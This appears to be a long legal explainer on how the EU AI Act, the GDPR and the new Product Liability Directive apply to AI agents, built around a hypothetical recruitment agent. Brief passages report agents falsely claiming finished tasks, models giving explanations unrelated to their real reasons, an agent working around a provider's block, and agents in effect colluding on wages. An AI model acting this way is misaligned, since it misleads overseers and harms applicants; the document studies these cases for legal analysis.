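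| It ranks applicants and rejects A | Meet the high-risk requirements (2027); make the agent disclose that it is AI | Inform applicants (2027) | The Act doesn't forbid automatic rejection, though data protection law restricts it |
| It uses T's test | Have a written agreement with suppliers (2027) | Check input data it controls (2027) | T may owe S and E nothing |
| It makes B an offer | Let an overseer intervene (2027); disclosure again | Give the overseer time and authority to do so (2027) | The Act doesn't settle whether the offer binds E |

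M has only the basic duties of a model provider, because its model is below the computing threshold for systemic risk. But the European Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, and it says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such decisions. The Act's prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities already apply. If the agent discovered that B was in debt and used this to press B into a harmful contract, S and E could both be in breach of these prohibitions.

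The unapproved offer does not in itself breach the Act. From December 2027, the authority would ask whether S had given R a way to stop the agent and whether R had any chance to use it. If R could not see the offers the agent sent, the fault is mostly in S's design. If R could see them but E had assigned R to watch 12 agents at once, E bears more of the responsibility.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers assumes that they know each other. When an agent picks a tool while it is running, there is no such agreement, and the Act provides no way to make the tool's owner, here T, cooperate. T might have its own duties if its test is an AI system for assessing applicants, which is also a high-risk use, but it has none if the test is an ordinary quiz.

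S can avoid most of this by limiting the agent to an approved list of tools. An agent that can search for new tools is more useful, but S chose to sell it that way and remains the provider of the whole agent. An authority therefore seems to have little reason to accept "we didn't know which test it would use" as an excuse.

### What the agent has to disclose

The transparency duties in Article 50 already apply, unlike most of the duties in the table. In its July guidelines, the European Commission applies them to any agent that can interact with people, including the person who instructs it. Its examples include agents that make bookings, manage correspondence and negotiate contracts.

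Under the guidelines, S must design the agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, so the messages to A and B should make clear that an AI agent is writing for E. S can't always predict when an agent will encounter a person, so it must build in disclosure for every situation where this is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to E's staff at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, including when it has relied on another agent's output.

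Exchanges between agents are exempt if their output isn't meant to reach a person. An e-mail is also exempt if R has properly reviewed it and then sent it as A's main correspondent, but not if R merely could have reviewed it. A separate duty requires a machine-readable mark on synthetic content. Mishcon de Reya explains that this duty covers the parts of an agent's work that people can perceive, not the intermediate steps, so the text of B's offer needs a mark but the agent's plan does not.

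The article only requires S to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The duty to name E, which comes from the non-binding guidelines, goes further, so a provider might challenge it. But naming E is the more useful half of the disclosure, because A gains little from learning that a machine wrote the rejection without also learning which company to complain to.

### Does the offer bind E?

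Agents have already made bad deals for their users, though the best-known examples so far are comic. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. At Anthropic's offices, Claude sold metal cubes below cost. At The Wall Street Journal's offices, it gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

Whether such a deal is binding depends on national contract law, because the EU has no general law of contract. A legal agent is normally a person with power to act for someone else. Software is not a person, so courts tend to treat its messages as coming from whoever uses it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this approach in 2012 in a case about an automated flight booking. It held that the meaning of a declaration depends on how a human recipient would reasonably understand it, not on how the computer processed it.

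On that reasoning, B can probably hold E to €62,000, since the figure is generous but believable. If the agent had offered €620,000, B should have realised something was wrong. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country adopts it, contains a similar rule. It attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if they knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected it.

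E may have a defence under national rules on mistake, but a poor deal alone is rarely enough. Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose setting limits before agents act, through a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to risk and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. E could, for example, let the agent book interviews alone, require approval for advertising and leave job offers to people. An internal limit would not necessarily protect E against B, who can't see it. A statutory list could protect E, but if the law made such offers void, someone who had already resigned from another job to accept one would bear the loss.

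### An agent with no single purpose

S's agent is clearly high-risk because S sells it for recruitment. Suppose E instead uses a general office agent from M and asks it to reduce costs in the warehouse. The agent reads the attendance records, ranks the staff and recommends three people for dismissal. Assessing workers in this way is a high-risk use, but M didn't advertise the agent for this and E didn't ask for it.

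DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose tool, not the provider, defines its intended purpose. This describes office use fairly well but is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which expressly ties the intended purpose to what the provider specifies. It also fits this case poorly, because the user's purpose was to save money.

The European Commission's draft guidelines place the burden on the agent's provider, which must consistently exclude high-risk uses if it doesn't want the agent to count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as much-needed clarity. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of general agents either to restrict high-risk uses through contracts and technical measures, or to design for the strictest risk class they can foresee.

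The best argument for the Commission's approach is that only M can reliably stop its agent from ranking staff. E may not know about the ranking until it receives the recommendation. But a technical block is hard to design. An agent that can't read attendance records can't organise a shift rota, and one that can read them can work out who is often ill. If M excludes personnel decisions in every document and adds a reasonable block, and the agent finds a way around it, the ranking is outside the intended purpose. M may then not have a provider's duties for a high-risk system, and E could argue that it doesn't have them either because it never changed the agent's purpose. The draft doesn't resolve that case.

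### When behaviour drifts

An agent that stores records of its work can also change after the sale without anyone altering it. Suppose S's recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates E's managers liked. In January, it scores CVs with a career break two points below otherwise identical ones, which is within the three-point limit in S's technical file. By June, the difference is seven points, although nobody has retrained the agent.

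*AI Agents Under EU Law* is the most detailed treatment of this problem so far. It compares the Act with the Code of Practice, the Omnibus proposals and the working drafts of the technical standards as of January 2026. Most of those drafts were confidential, so the authors largely inferred from the Act's requirements what a standard would have to contain. They sorted agents into nine kinds, from customer service to healthcare, and worked out which EU laws each kind's typical actions would trigger, but they did not test any agents.

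The rules for an agent under the Act depend heavily on what it is used for. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes may be subject only to transparency rules. In their twelve-step compliance process for providers, Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a list of everything the agent can do to the outside world, the data and systems it touches, and the people it can affect.

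They distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour changes:

- It adapts as planned, for instance by choosing among documented tools. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- It goes on learning, so that the model's parameters change. This may be a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't cover it.
- It drifts, because memories accumulate or it combines its tools in ways the provider had not anticipated.

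The June version of S's agent has drifted. The drift may well count as a substantial modification, since S didn't plan it and it takes the agent over S's limit. The definition doesn't require anyone to have decided on the change. If the drift does count, the agent would need a new conformity assessment.

S can still be responsible for the change, because it remains the provider. Under Article 25, another company takes over as provider only if it *makes* a substantial modification, and nobody made this one. S could argue that E's managers caused the drift by giving feedback, but that argument would be weak if S had designed the agent to learn from feedback and told E to supply it.

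It is harder to say how much drift S can approve in advance. Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them beforehand and documented them in the initial assessment. Nannini and colleagues doubt that this covers gradual drift, since S can set limits on the drift but can't predict where within them the system will end up. S might document the three-point limit and have the agent clear its memory whenever it exceeds that limit. The Commission has not explained whether documenting the limit, but not each change, is enough.

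### Are drifting agents banned?

Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently be placed on the EU market". They argue that if S can't tell whether its agent still behaves as it did during the assessment, S can't meet the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

The paper is wrong about the timing, because the high-risk requirements did not apply when it came out in April 2026 and still don't apply to recruitment. S could sell a drifting agent today without breaching them. It might also be able to continue after December 2027 under the exemption for systems already on the market, because an agent can drift a long way without any change to its design.

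The claim is much stronger as a forecast. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and a provider that can't distinguish a two-point bias from a seven-point one can't honestly declare that its system does. But the claim depends heavily on the word "untraceable". The Act does not require perfect prediction. S could save a copy of the agent's memory, tools and rules every week, run the same pairs of invented CVs through it, and suspend it if the difference exceeded three points. The paper recommends measures like these.

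Such tests will never cover everything. If an agent has ten tools and uses one at each of six steps, there are a million possible sequences. At a minute each, S would need almost two years to try them all. With four tools there are 4,096 sequences, which would take less than three days. S can therefore make its agent easier to test by giving it fewer tools, but the agent will be less useful.

It is also unclear what S should measure. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and many of the tasks people give to agents don't have one. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. S can test for a career-break penalty because it knows what to look for, but it barely makes sense to ask whether the agent's plan for filling a vacancy was "accurate".

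The ban probably exists, but it is narrow and not yet in force. It would apply to providers that sell a changing agent for a high-risk use without a built-in way to detect the changes. S assesses its own system, so there might be nobody to stop it from selling such an agent.

### 2,400 actions in ten minutes

Suppose the agent takes six actions for each of the 400 applicants and finishes in ten minutes. If R spent 20 seconds reviewing each of the 2,400 actions, the review would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, which is too long for the agent to be worth buying.

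Article 14 doesn't require this. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, so R can check many actions afterwards or not at all. Nannini and colleagues argue that later review isn't enough for irreversible actions, such as payments and e-mails to outsiders, if it would leave an unacceptable risk. In those cases the agent should wait for approval, but it can carry on with steps that don't depend on the decision.

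Restricting oversight to consequential actions helps only when there are few of them. It works well for the offer to B, because R can see in a minute that €62,000 is above the budget. It works less well for rejections. If the agent proposes to reject 380 people, R has to skim CVs again.

Fixed limits can do part of R's job. Nannini and colleagues stress that an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "do not delete files", is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The limit has to be in the software around the model. E's personnel system could refuse to issue any offer above €48,000, whatever the agent had concluded about B. Likewise, an agent that only summarises e-mails should have no means of sending them.

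In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents. Its rule of thumb is that, without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. A recruitment agent that handles rejections by itself could easily combine all three, since it reads CVs from strangers, and some of these reveal a disability or an ethnic origin. The authority also made clear that the organisation deploying an agent remains responsible for the data, even when the agent acts autonomously.

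R also needs reliable information about what the agent has done. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. If R wants to know whether A received a rejection, the mail server's records are better evidence than the agent's summary.

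E is still responsible even if the agent acted too fast to check, because E decided how many vacancies it would handle and which actions needed approval, within the settings S provided. The agent's speed makes it less plausible to blame R, which is perhaps an advantage.

### Several agents, one bad result

Suppose A also has an agent, which arranges A's interviews. Because of a small fault, it confirms one appointment twice. The job board's agent treats this as carelessness and lowers A's reliability score. S's agent reads the score and rejects A. Each agent did roughly what its provider intended.

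Nannini and colleagues cite research that identifies three ways such interactions can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The Act deals with these failures only at the level of the individual system. S must make its agent as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems and, where relevant, must analyse that interaction as part of its monitoring. S doesn't have to examine the job board's agent, and it probably couldn't.

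The Commission's draft rule that linked components count as one system partly solves the problem. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the rule also covers agents that supply data to a decision-making system. This makes sense if S assembled the parts, but it helps less if three companies' agents happened to interact online, because the combined system then has no obvious provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds it unclear where a system ends when several components work together and which company then has the provider's duties. Even within one product, a main agent and its three helpers could be one system or four, depending on whether anyone sells the helpers separately.

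This matters less to A than it might seem, because E has to answer for the rejection whichever agent made the first mistake. S will have to explain why its agent relied on a score it could not check. Compensation raises separate questions about proof.

The reply is much weaker when no single decision caused the harm. For example, ten employers' agents might read each other's job advertisements every hour and gradually settle on the same low wage. Each employer could explain its own offer, and no applicant would have been treated worse than another. Competition law might apply to the employers if their agents had in effect coordinated, but the AI Act makes nobody responsible for monitoring all ten. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many hands problem" and argue that duties to disclose information along the value chain do not solve it.

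### When a private person gives the instructions

The Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. In the July guidelines, the European Commission interprets "professional" broadly to include freelance work and any activity from which someone regularly earns money. A private user who posts a deepfake on social media is still exempt, but the system's provider must mark the images.

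Suppose a job seeker tells an AI agent to "get me some interviews", and it sends out 200 applications that mention a certificate the job seeker doesn't have. The Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use probably covers the job seeker, even though looking for a job relates to their occupation. The exemption makes little difference here, because a general assistant used in this way is not high-risk, and even a company using it would have few duties as a deployer. If the job seeker knew that the applications mentioned the certificate, an employer can rely on contract law, and perhaps on criminal law.

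The exemption has more effect when a private person uses an agent to decide about someone else. Suppose a parent asks a general-purpose agent to rank 30 applicants for a nanny job. From December 2027, an agency doing the same would have to assign a competent overseer, keep logs and tell the applicants that it was using AI. The parent presumably has none of these duties, because the hiring is for a household and not a business. One can defend this by arguing that parents do not have to document how they choose a nanny without AI either, and that the agent's provider is much better placed to prevent bias.

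But the provider may have no high-risk duties. If M clearly excludes recruitment and the parent uses the agent for it anyway, M has not supplied a high-risk system, and nobody has to answer to the 30 applicants for the ranking under the Act's high-risk rules. Read literally, Article 25 might make the parent the provider instead, because any third party that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, and the exemption covers only the obligations of deployers. The parent would then have to carry out a conformity assessment before choosing a nanny, an absurd result that a court would surely look for a way to avoid.

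## What can a person demand after an AI-assisted decision?

The applicants for the nanny job may have nobody to ask about their ranking, but A can ask E, because E used the system as a business. Article 86 of the AI Act gives A a right to an explanation, but it will be of little use before December 2027. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, already gives A stronger rights, though mainly when no human played a real part in the decision.

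### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 entitles A to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in the decision and of the decision's main elements. As the European Commission's *Article 86* sets out, the right depends on three conditions:

- E took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
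- The decision has legal effects for A, or affects A in a similarly significant way.
- A considers that it has harmed A's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Losing a job opportunity should be significant enough. The last condition depends on A's own view, so A doesn't have to prove discrimination first. That is sensible, because A may need the explanation to find out whether there was discrimination.

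Article 86 applies even though R was involved, because it covers decisions that people take with the help of a system's output. It gives A a right to answers from E, as the deployer, but not from S or M.

E might write: "Our software ranked 400 applicants by how long they were likely to stay. You came 312th. A recruiter looked at your CV and the ranking, and we interviewed the top 20." This describes the system's role fairly well but doesn't explain why A came 312th. E could argue that Article 86 doesn't expressly require an account of the system's reasoning. A could reply that if the career break caused the low rank, it was a main element of the decision. A's reading seems better, because an explanation that leaves out the reason is hardly "meaningful". No court has decided this yet.

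EU or national law can restrict the right, for example to protect a criminal investigation. The right also applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical impact, since it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. The restriction to high-risk systems is serious, because if S had exempted its system from that class, A would have no right under Article 86, even if S's reasons were poor. The overlap with the GDPR matters less in hiring, because employers usually have someone like R, so the GDPR's right may not apply.

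A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. This is still formally correct, but the right has no practical effect while no system is legally high-risk, as with the duty to report serious incidents. A probably can't get around this by arguing that Article 86 refers to Annex III and that nobody postponed the annexes. Annex III is by its own title a list of the systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", and Article 6(2) doesn't apply until 2 December 2027.

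### Complaining to an authority

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The law firm Steptoe points out that companies can complain as well as individuals, and they don't need a specific interest in the case. A trade union could therefore complain about S's system without first finding a rejected applicant.

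The European Commission expects individual complaints to be essential to enforcing the Act. But the authority only has to take them into account and handle them under its own procedures. Under Article 85, A has no right to an investigation, a decision or a reply by a certain date, and the authority can't award A compensation. The legislators assumed in Recital 170 that EU and national law already provided effective remedies.

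People who complain under the GDPR are in a stronger position. A data protection authority must investigate to an appropriate extent and tell A about the progress or outcome within three months. A can go to court if the authority doesn't do this, or if A disagrees with its decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that courts must review such decisions in full.

Article 85 already applies, but in December 2026 A could use it only for rules in force by then, for instance if E's recruitment chatbot had pretended to be human. From December 2027, A may do better to approach an equality body. Under the amended Article 77, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, such a body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if the documents don't show whether the system discriminates. The authority could then test the system on CVs with and without a career break. Confidentiality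 rules would still prevent the authorities from passing S's trade secrets to A.

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Recital 71 gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so E must comply with it even if A never objects.

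There are three exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. An applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse consent, so E shouldn't rely on consent. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that automated first selection may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. E has only 400, which two recruiters could read in about a day at two minutes each.

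Even when the contract or consent exception applies, E must let A obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, which a CV can easily reveal.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, A can ask whether E made such a decision and demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. E normally has a month to reply.

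| | Article 86 of the AI Act | Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Covers decisions people take using the system's output | Cover decisions without real human involvement |
| Systems | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Any automated processing of personal data |
| What A can demand | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the system used A's data; usually also human review |
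| Who must answer | The deployer | The controller, sometimes including whoever made a score |
| Useful to A in December 2026 | Almost certainly not | Yes |

E will probably say that Article 22 doesn't apply because R made the decision. Under the authorities' guidelines, token involvement isn't enough. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

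In the earlier calculation, R spent 20 seconds on each CV and changed about 14 of the 400 rankings, or 3.5%. The low number of changes doesn't prove that R rubber-stamped the ranking, because a good ranking needs few changes. The 20 seconds per CV are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, as is any rule that R must get a manager's permission to depart from the ranking.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

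Companies often buy a score from someone else. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice considered whether the company that produces the score can also be responsible for an automated decision.

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to banks and other businesses. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no further action against SCHUFA, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

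The Court of Justice held that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, so the remaining question was whether the score itself affected her significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, because the bank "draws strongly" on it (judgment quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox).

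The Court ruled this way mainly because, if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not use Article 15(1)(h) against SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score. At most she could use it against the bank, which generally wouldn't have that information. The Court therefore placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA.

The ruling did not free the bank from responsibility, because its refusal can be a second automated decision if nobody there really considers the application. The bank would then have its own duty to explain the refusal. The Court also seriously doubted that the German law on scoring could serve as one of the exceptions in Article 22, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

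*SCHUFA* may not apply directly to S, because the GDPR places these duties on the controller, and the company SCHUFA was the controller of its own database. If S only runs its software on E's applicants on E's instructions, S is normally a "processor" acting for E. In that case the ruling still helps A, who can argue that E made the real decision when it produced the ranking, before R looked at it. But A would have to ask E for the explanation, and S's main duty would be to help E answer.

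The job board in the multi-agent example is much more like SCHUFA, because it keeps reliability scores on job seekers and supplies them to many employers for purposes it has set itself. If E almost always rejects people with low scores, the job board may have made an automated decision about A. A could then demand an explanation from both the job board and E.

The job board's duties therefore depend partly on what its customers do. Suppose 50 employers buy its scores, and ten of them reject everyone who scores below 40 while the others treat the score as one factor among several. The job board may not know which employers do which. It could ask them, or forbid automatic cut-offs in its contracts, though a ban would not help it much if it never checked compliance. The simplest solution is to be ready to explain every score, which seems reasonable to expect of a business that sells judgements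 about people who are not its customers.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice decided how much the company has to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a question it had left open in *SCHUFA*. The dispute began with a phone contract for €10 a month.

A mobile operator refused a contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the company appealed, arguing that it had to protect a trade secret. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

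In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached Article 15(1)(h). The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that CK already had enough information, although the company had given her nothing more. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that produced the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check all this.

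The Court of Justice, which the second court consulted, confirmed that people have a right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complex they are, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't send her only a formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like this, it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

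For A, such an explanation might read: "You scored 63, and the last applicant we interviewed scored 68. Without your two-year career break, you would have scored 71." This is far more useful to A than the 70 billion parameters of M's model, because it identifies the factor that kept A from getting an interview. A can then contest that factor, for instance by explaining that the break was parental leave.

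They don't show whether the explanation is true, or whether the system treats women worse overall. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped with the first question, but those people have privacy rights too. The Court held that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case and decides what the person may see. A national rule can't decide the outcome in advance, so Austria could not, as a general rule, exclude access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

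This is a reasonable compromise. S doesn't have to send its scoring method to every rejected applicant, some of whom may work for competitors, but it can't settle the matter just by calling the method secret. The weakness is that the process can take years, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract, or even a job. More than five years passed between the order that CK won in 2019 and the Court's judgment in February 2025, and the Vienna court then still had to apply it.

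### Why E may be unable to explain

Both rulings assume that somebody knows how the system reached its result. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) warns that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence. Companies that connect AI services to their own software tend to log inputs and outputs, but often don't record the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the output.

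| What A wants to know | What would show it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of my data did the system use? | The CV as the system read it | S, perhaps E |
| What made the difference? | The prompt, settings and exact model version | S and M |
| How close was I to an interview? | The score and the cut-off | E and S |
| Did anyone really look? | R's actions and the time R spent | E, if it kept a record |

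Suppose E rejects A in December 2027 and A asks for an explanation in March 2028. S's log contains the score of 63 but not the model version, and M replaced the model in January. S runs A's CV through the system again and gets 70, which would have earned A an interview. An explanation based on this second run would describe the new model rather than the procedure "actually applied", and it might mislead A.

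Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem either. A chatbot can easily produce a sensible explanation of why someone was unsuitable, but that explanation may have little to do with what caused the ranking. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the right answer to every example was option A. The models then tended to choose option A on new questions too, and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern.

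Most of the missing records are small. The text of a CV, the prompt, the version number, the settings, the score and R's actions would take up perhaps 20 kilobytes per applicant, or eight megabytes for all 400. The Act's logging duties don't clearly require all of this, so E should ask for it in its contract with S. But a version number helps less once M has withdrawn that version. The GDPR also requires E to delete personal data it no longer needs, so A would be wise to ask soon.

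If another company has the information, the authorities can often get it. A data protection authority can demand information from processors as well as controllers, so it can require S to provide it. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. A can't use these powers directly, and they don't help if the record was never made.

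E's silence may still count against it. In *Meister* (2012), an employer in Germany twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin for the same job, without an interview or reasons. The Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave her no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But it also held that a court could consider the employer's refusal to give her any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. So E can't safely assume that it is better off without records. A's access to evidence in a claim for damages depends on further rules.

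### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a reform of data law, but the proposal is not yet law. It is also called the Digital Omnibus, but it is separate from the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026.

The new Article 22 would list the cases in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Commission presents this mainly as a clarification, but it could be a large change for E, because E would no longer have to show that 400 CVs were too many for its recruiters to read. A could still ask for human intervention and contest the result, but only after the rejection, and many applicants would never ask.

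This would arguably be more honest than paying R to approve a list. E would have to admit that the decision was automated, and A would have a clear right to the explanation that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires. But E would also have less reason to give anyone time to read the CVs before it sends the rejections.

The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the reform on 11 February 2026, according to a Council of the EU document. In March, in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a first Council compromise because it removed several of the changes to data protection law that EDRi considered most dangerous. EDRi still recommended rejecting the whole proposal.

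The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The public debate has concentrated on other parts of the reform. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, highlights the Council's decision to keep the existing definition of personal data and its plans for AI training and cookies. Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions can negotiate a final text. Until a new law applies, E must comply with the current Article 22.

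## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

A might learn the reason for the rejection from an explanation, but may also want compensation. The AI Act's fines can't provide it because the money goes to public funds. *Europe struggles to address AI liability*, published by CEPA, a think tank on European policy, argues that the Act concentrates on safe design and doesn't deal with the harm that even a safely developed system can cause.

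People seeking compensation need liability law, which has two main forms. Under *fault liability*, a company pays for harm it caused carelessly or on purpose. Under *strict liability*, it pays even if it was careful. The EU has had common rules on strict liability for defective products since 1985, while fault liability is mostly national law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 rules. Member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, before a correction). The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

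In EU product law, "placing on the market" normally refers to each individual item. A device sold in 2027 should therefore come under the new directive even if the same model first went on sale in 2024. The AI Act is less strict, because its exemption for existing high-risk systems depends on when the first unit was sold. An old product can also count as new if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. What counts as an individual item is less clear when thousands of customers use the same program on one server.

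Few countries put the directive into national law early. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). At least four of the 27 had therefore finished by 6 December, and probably more, because several parliaments planned to vote in the autumn. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

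The delay matters because a directive binds states, not companies. An injured person in a country that hasn't passed a law to implement the directive can't enforce it directly against a manufacturer. Once the deadline has passed, the courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The state may also have to compensate people who lose out, under the principle the Court of Justice established in *Francovich* (1991).

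The directive treats software as a product, which had long been disputed. This includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. Information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify, because its answer is information but the chatbot is software, and software that produces dangerous instructions is arguably unsafe.

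### Which harms count

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes

If one of these occurs, the compensation must cover all the resulting material losses, such as medical bills and lost income. National law determines whether it also covers pain and suffering. In recital 24, the European Union explains that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability under the directive. (Pure economic loss is lost money without any injury or damage to property.)

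| What happens | Covered by the directive? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-controlled insulin pump injures a patient | Yes | Fault law, for instance against a careless doctor |
| An agent deletes private photographs | Yes, if the user suffers a loss | Contract |
| An agent loses its user's money | No | Contract, payment law and, in some countries, fault law |
| E rejects A because of a discriminatory ranking | No | Equality law and sometimes data protection law |

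### An insulin pump injures a patient

Suppose company D sells an insulin pump whose AI system sets the insulin dose. D built the system on a supplier's model. Patient P buys a pump in January 2027, and D updates it over the internet in May. In June, the pump gives P far too much insulin after a long walk. P faints, breaks a hip, and loses €30,000 in medical costs and earnings.

D is liable as the manufacturer if the pump was defective. The supplier is liable too if its model made the pump defective, because the model is a component. P can claim the full €30,000 from either, and the two companies then divide the cost between themselves. If D is outside the EU, P can also sue the importer or D's authorised representative. A seller is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the seller doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of P's request.

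Under EU product liability law, a company that sells a product under its own name, or substantially modifies it and puts it back on the market, counts as the manufacturer. The AI Act has a similar rule. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A small software supplier can at most get the manufacturer that uses its software to agree not to pass the cost on to it. Germany and Slovakia left the rule on these agreements out of their draft laws, according to the law firm Covington (2025), in Germany's case because the government thought ordinary contract law was enough.

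A doctor who only monitors the pump is not on the directive's list of liable parties. Neither are most organisations that the AI Act calls deployers, so P would have to show that they were at fault.

#### Was the pump defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, how it interacts with other products, and how its ability to learn affects its safety. If D designs a pump that can develop unexpected behaviour, D remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A warning in the manual that "dosing may occasionally be inaccurate" wouldn't make an unsafe pump safe.

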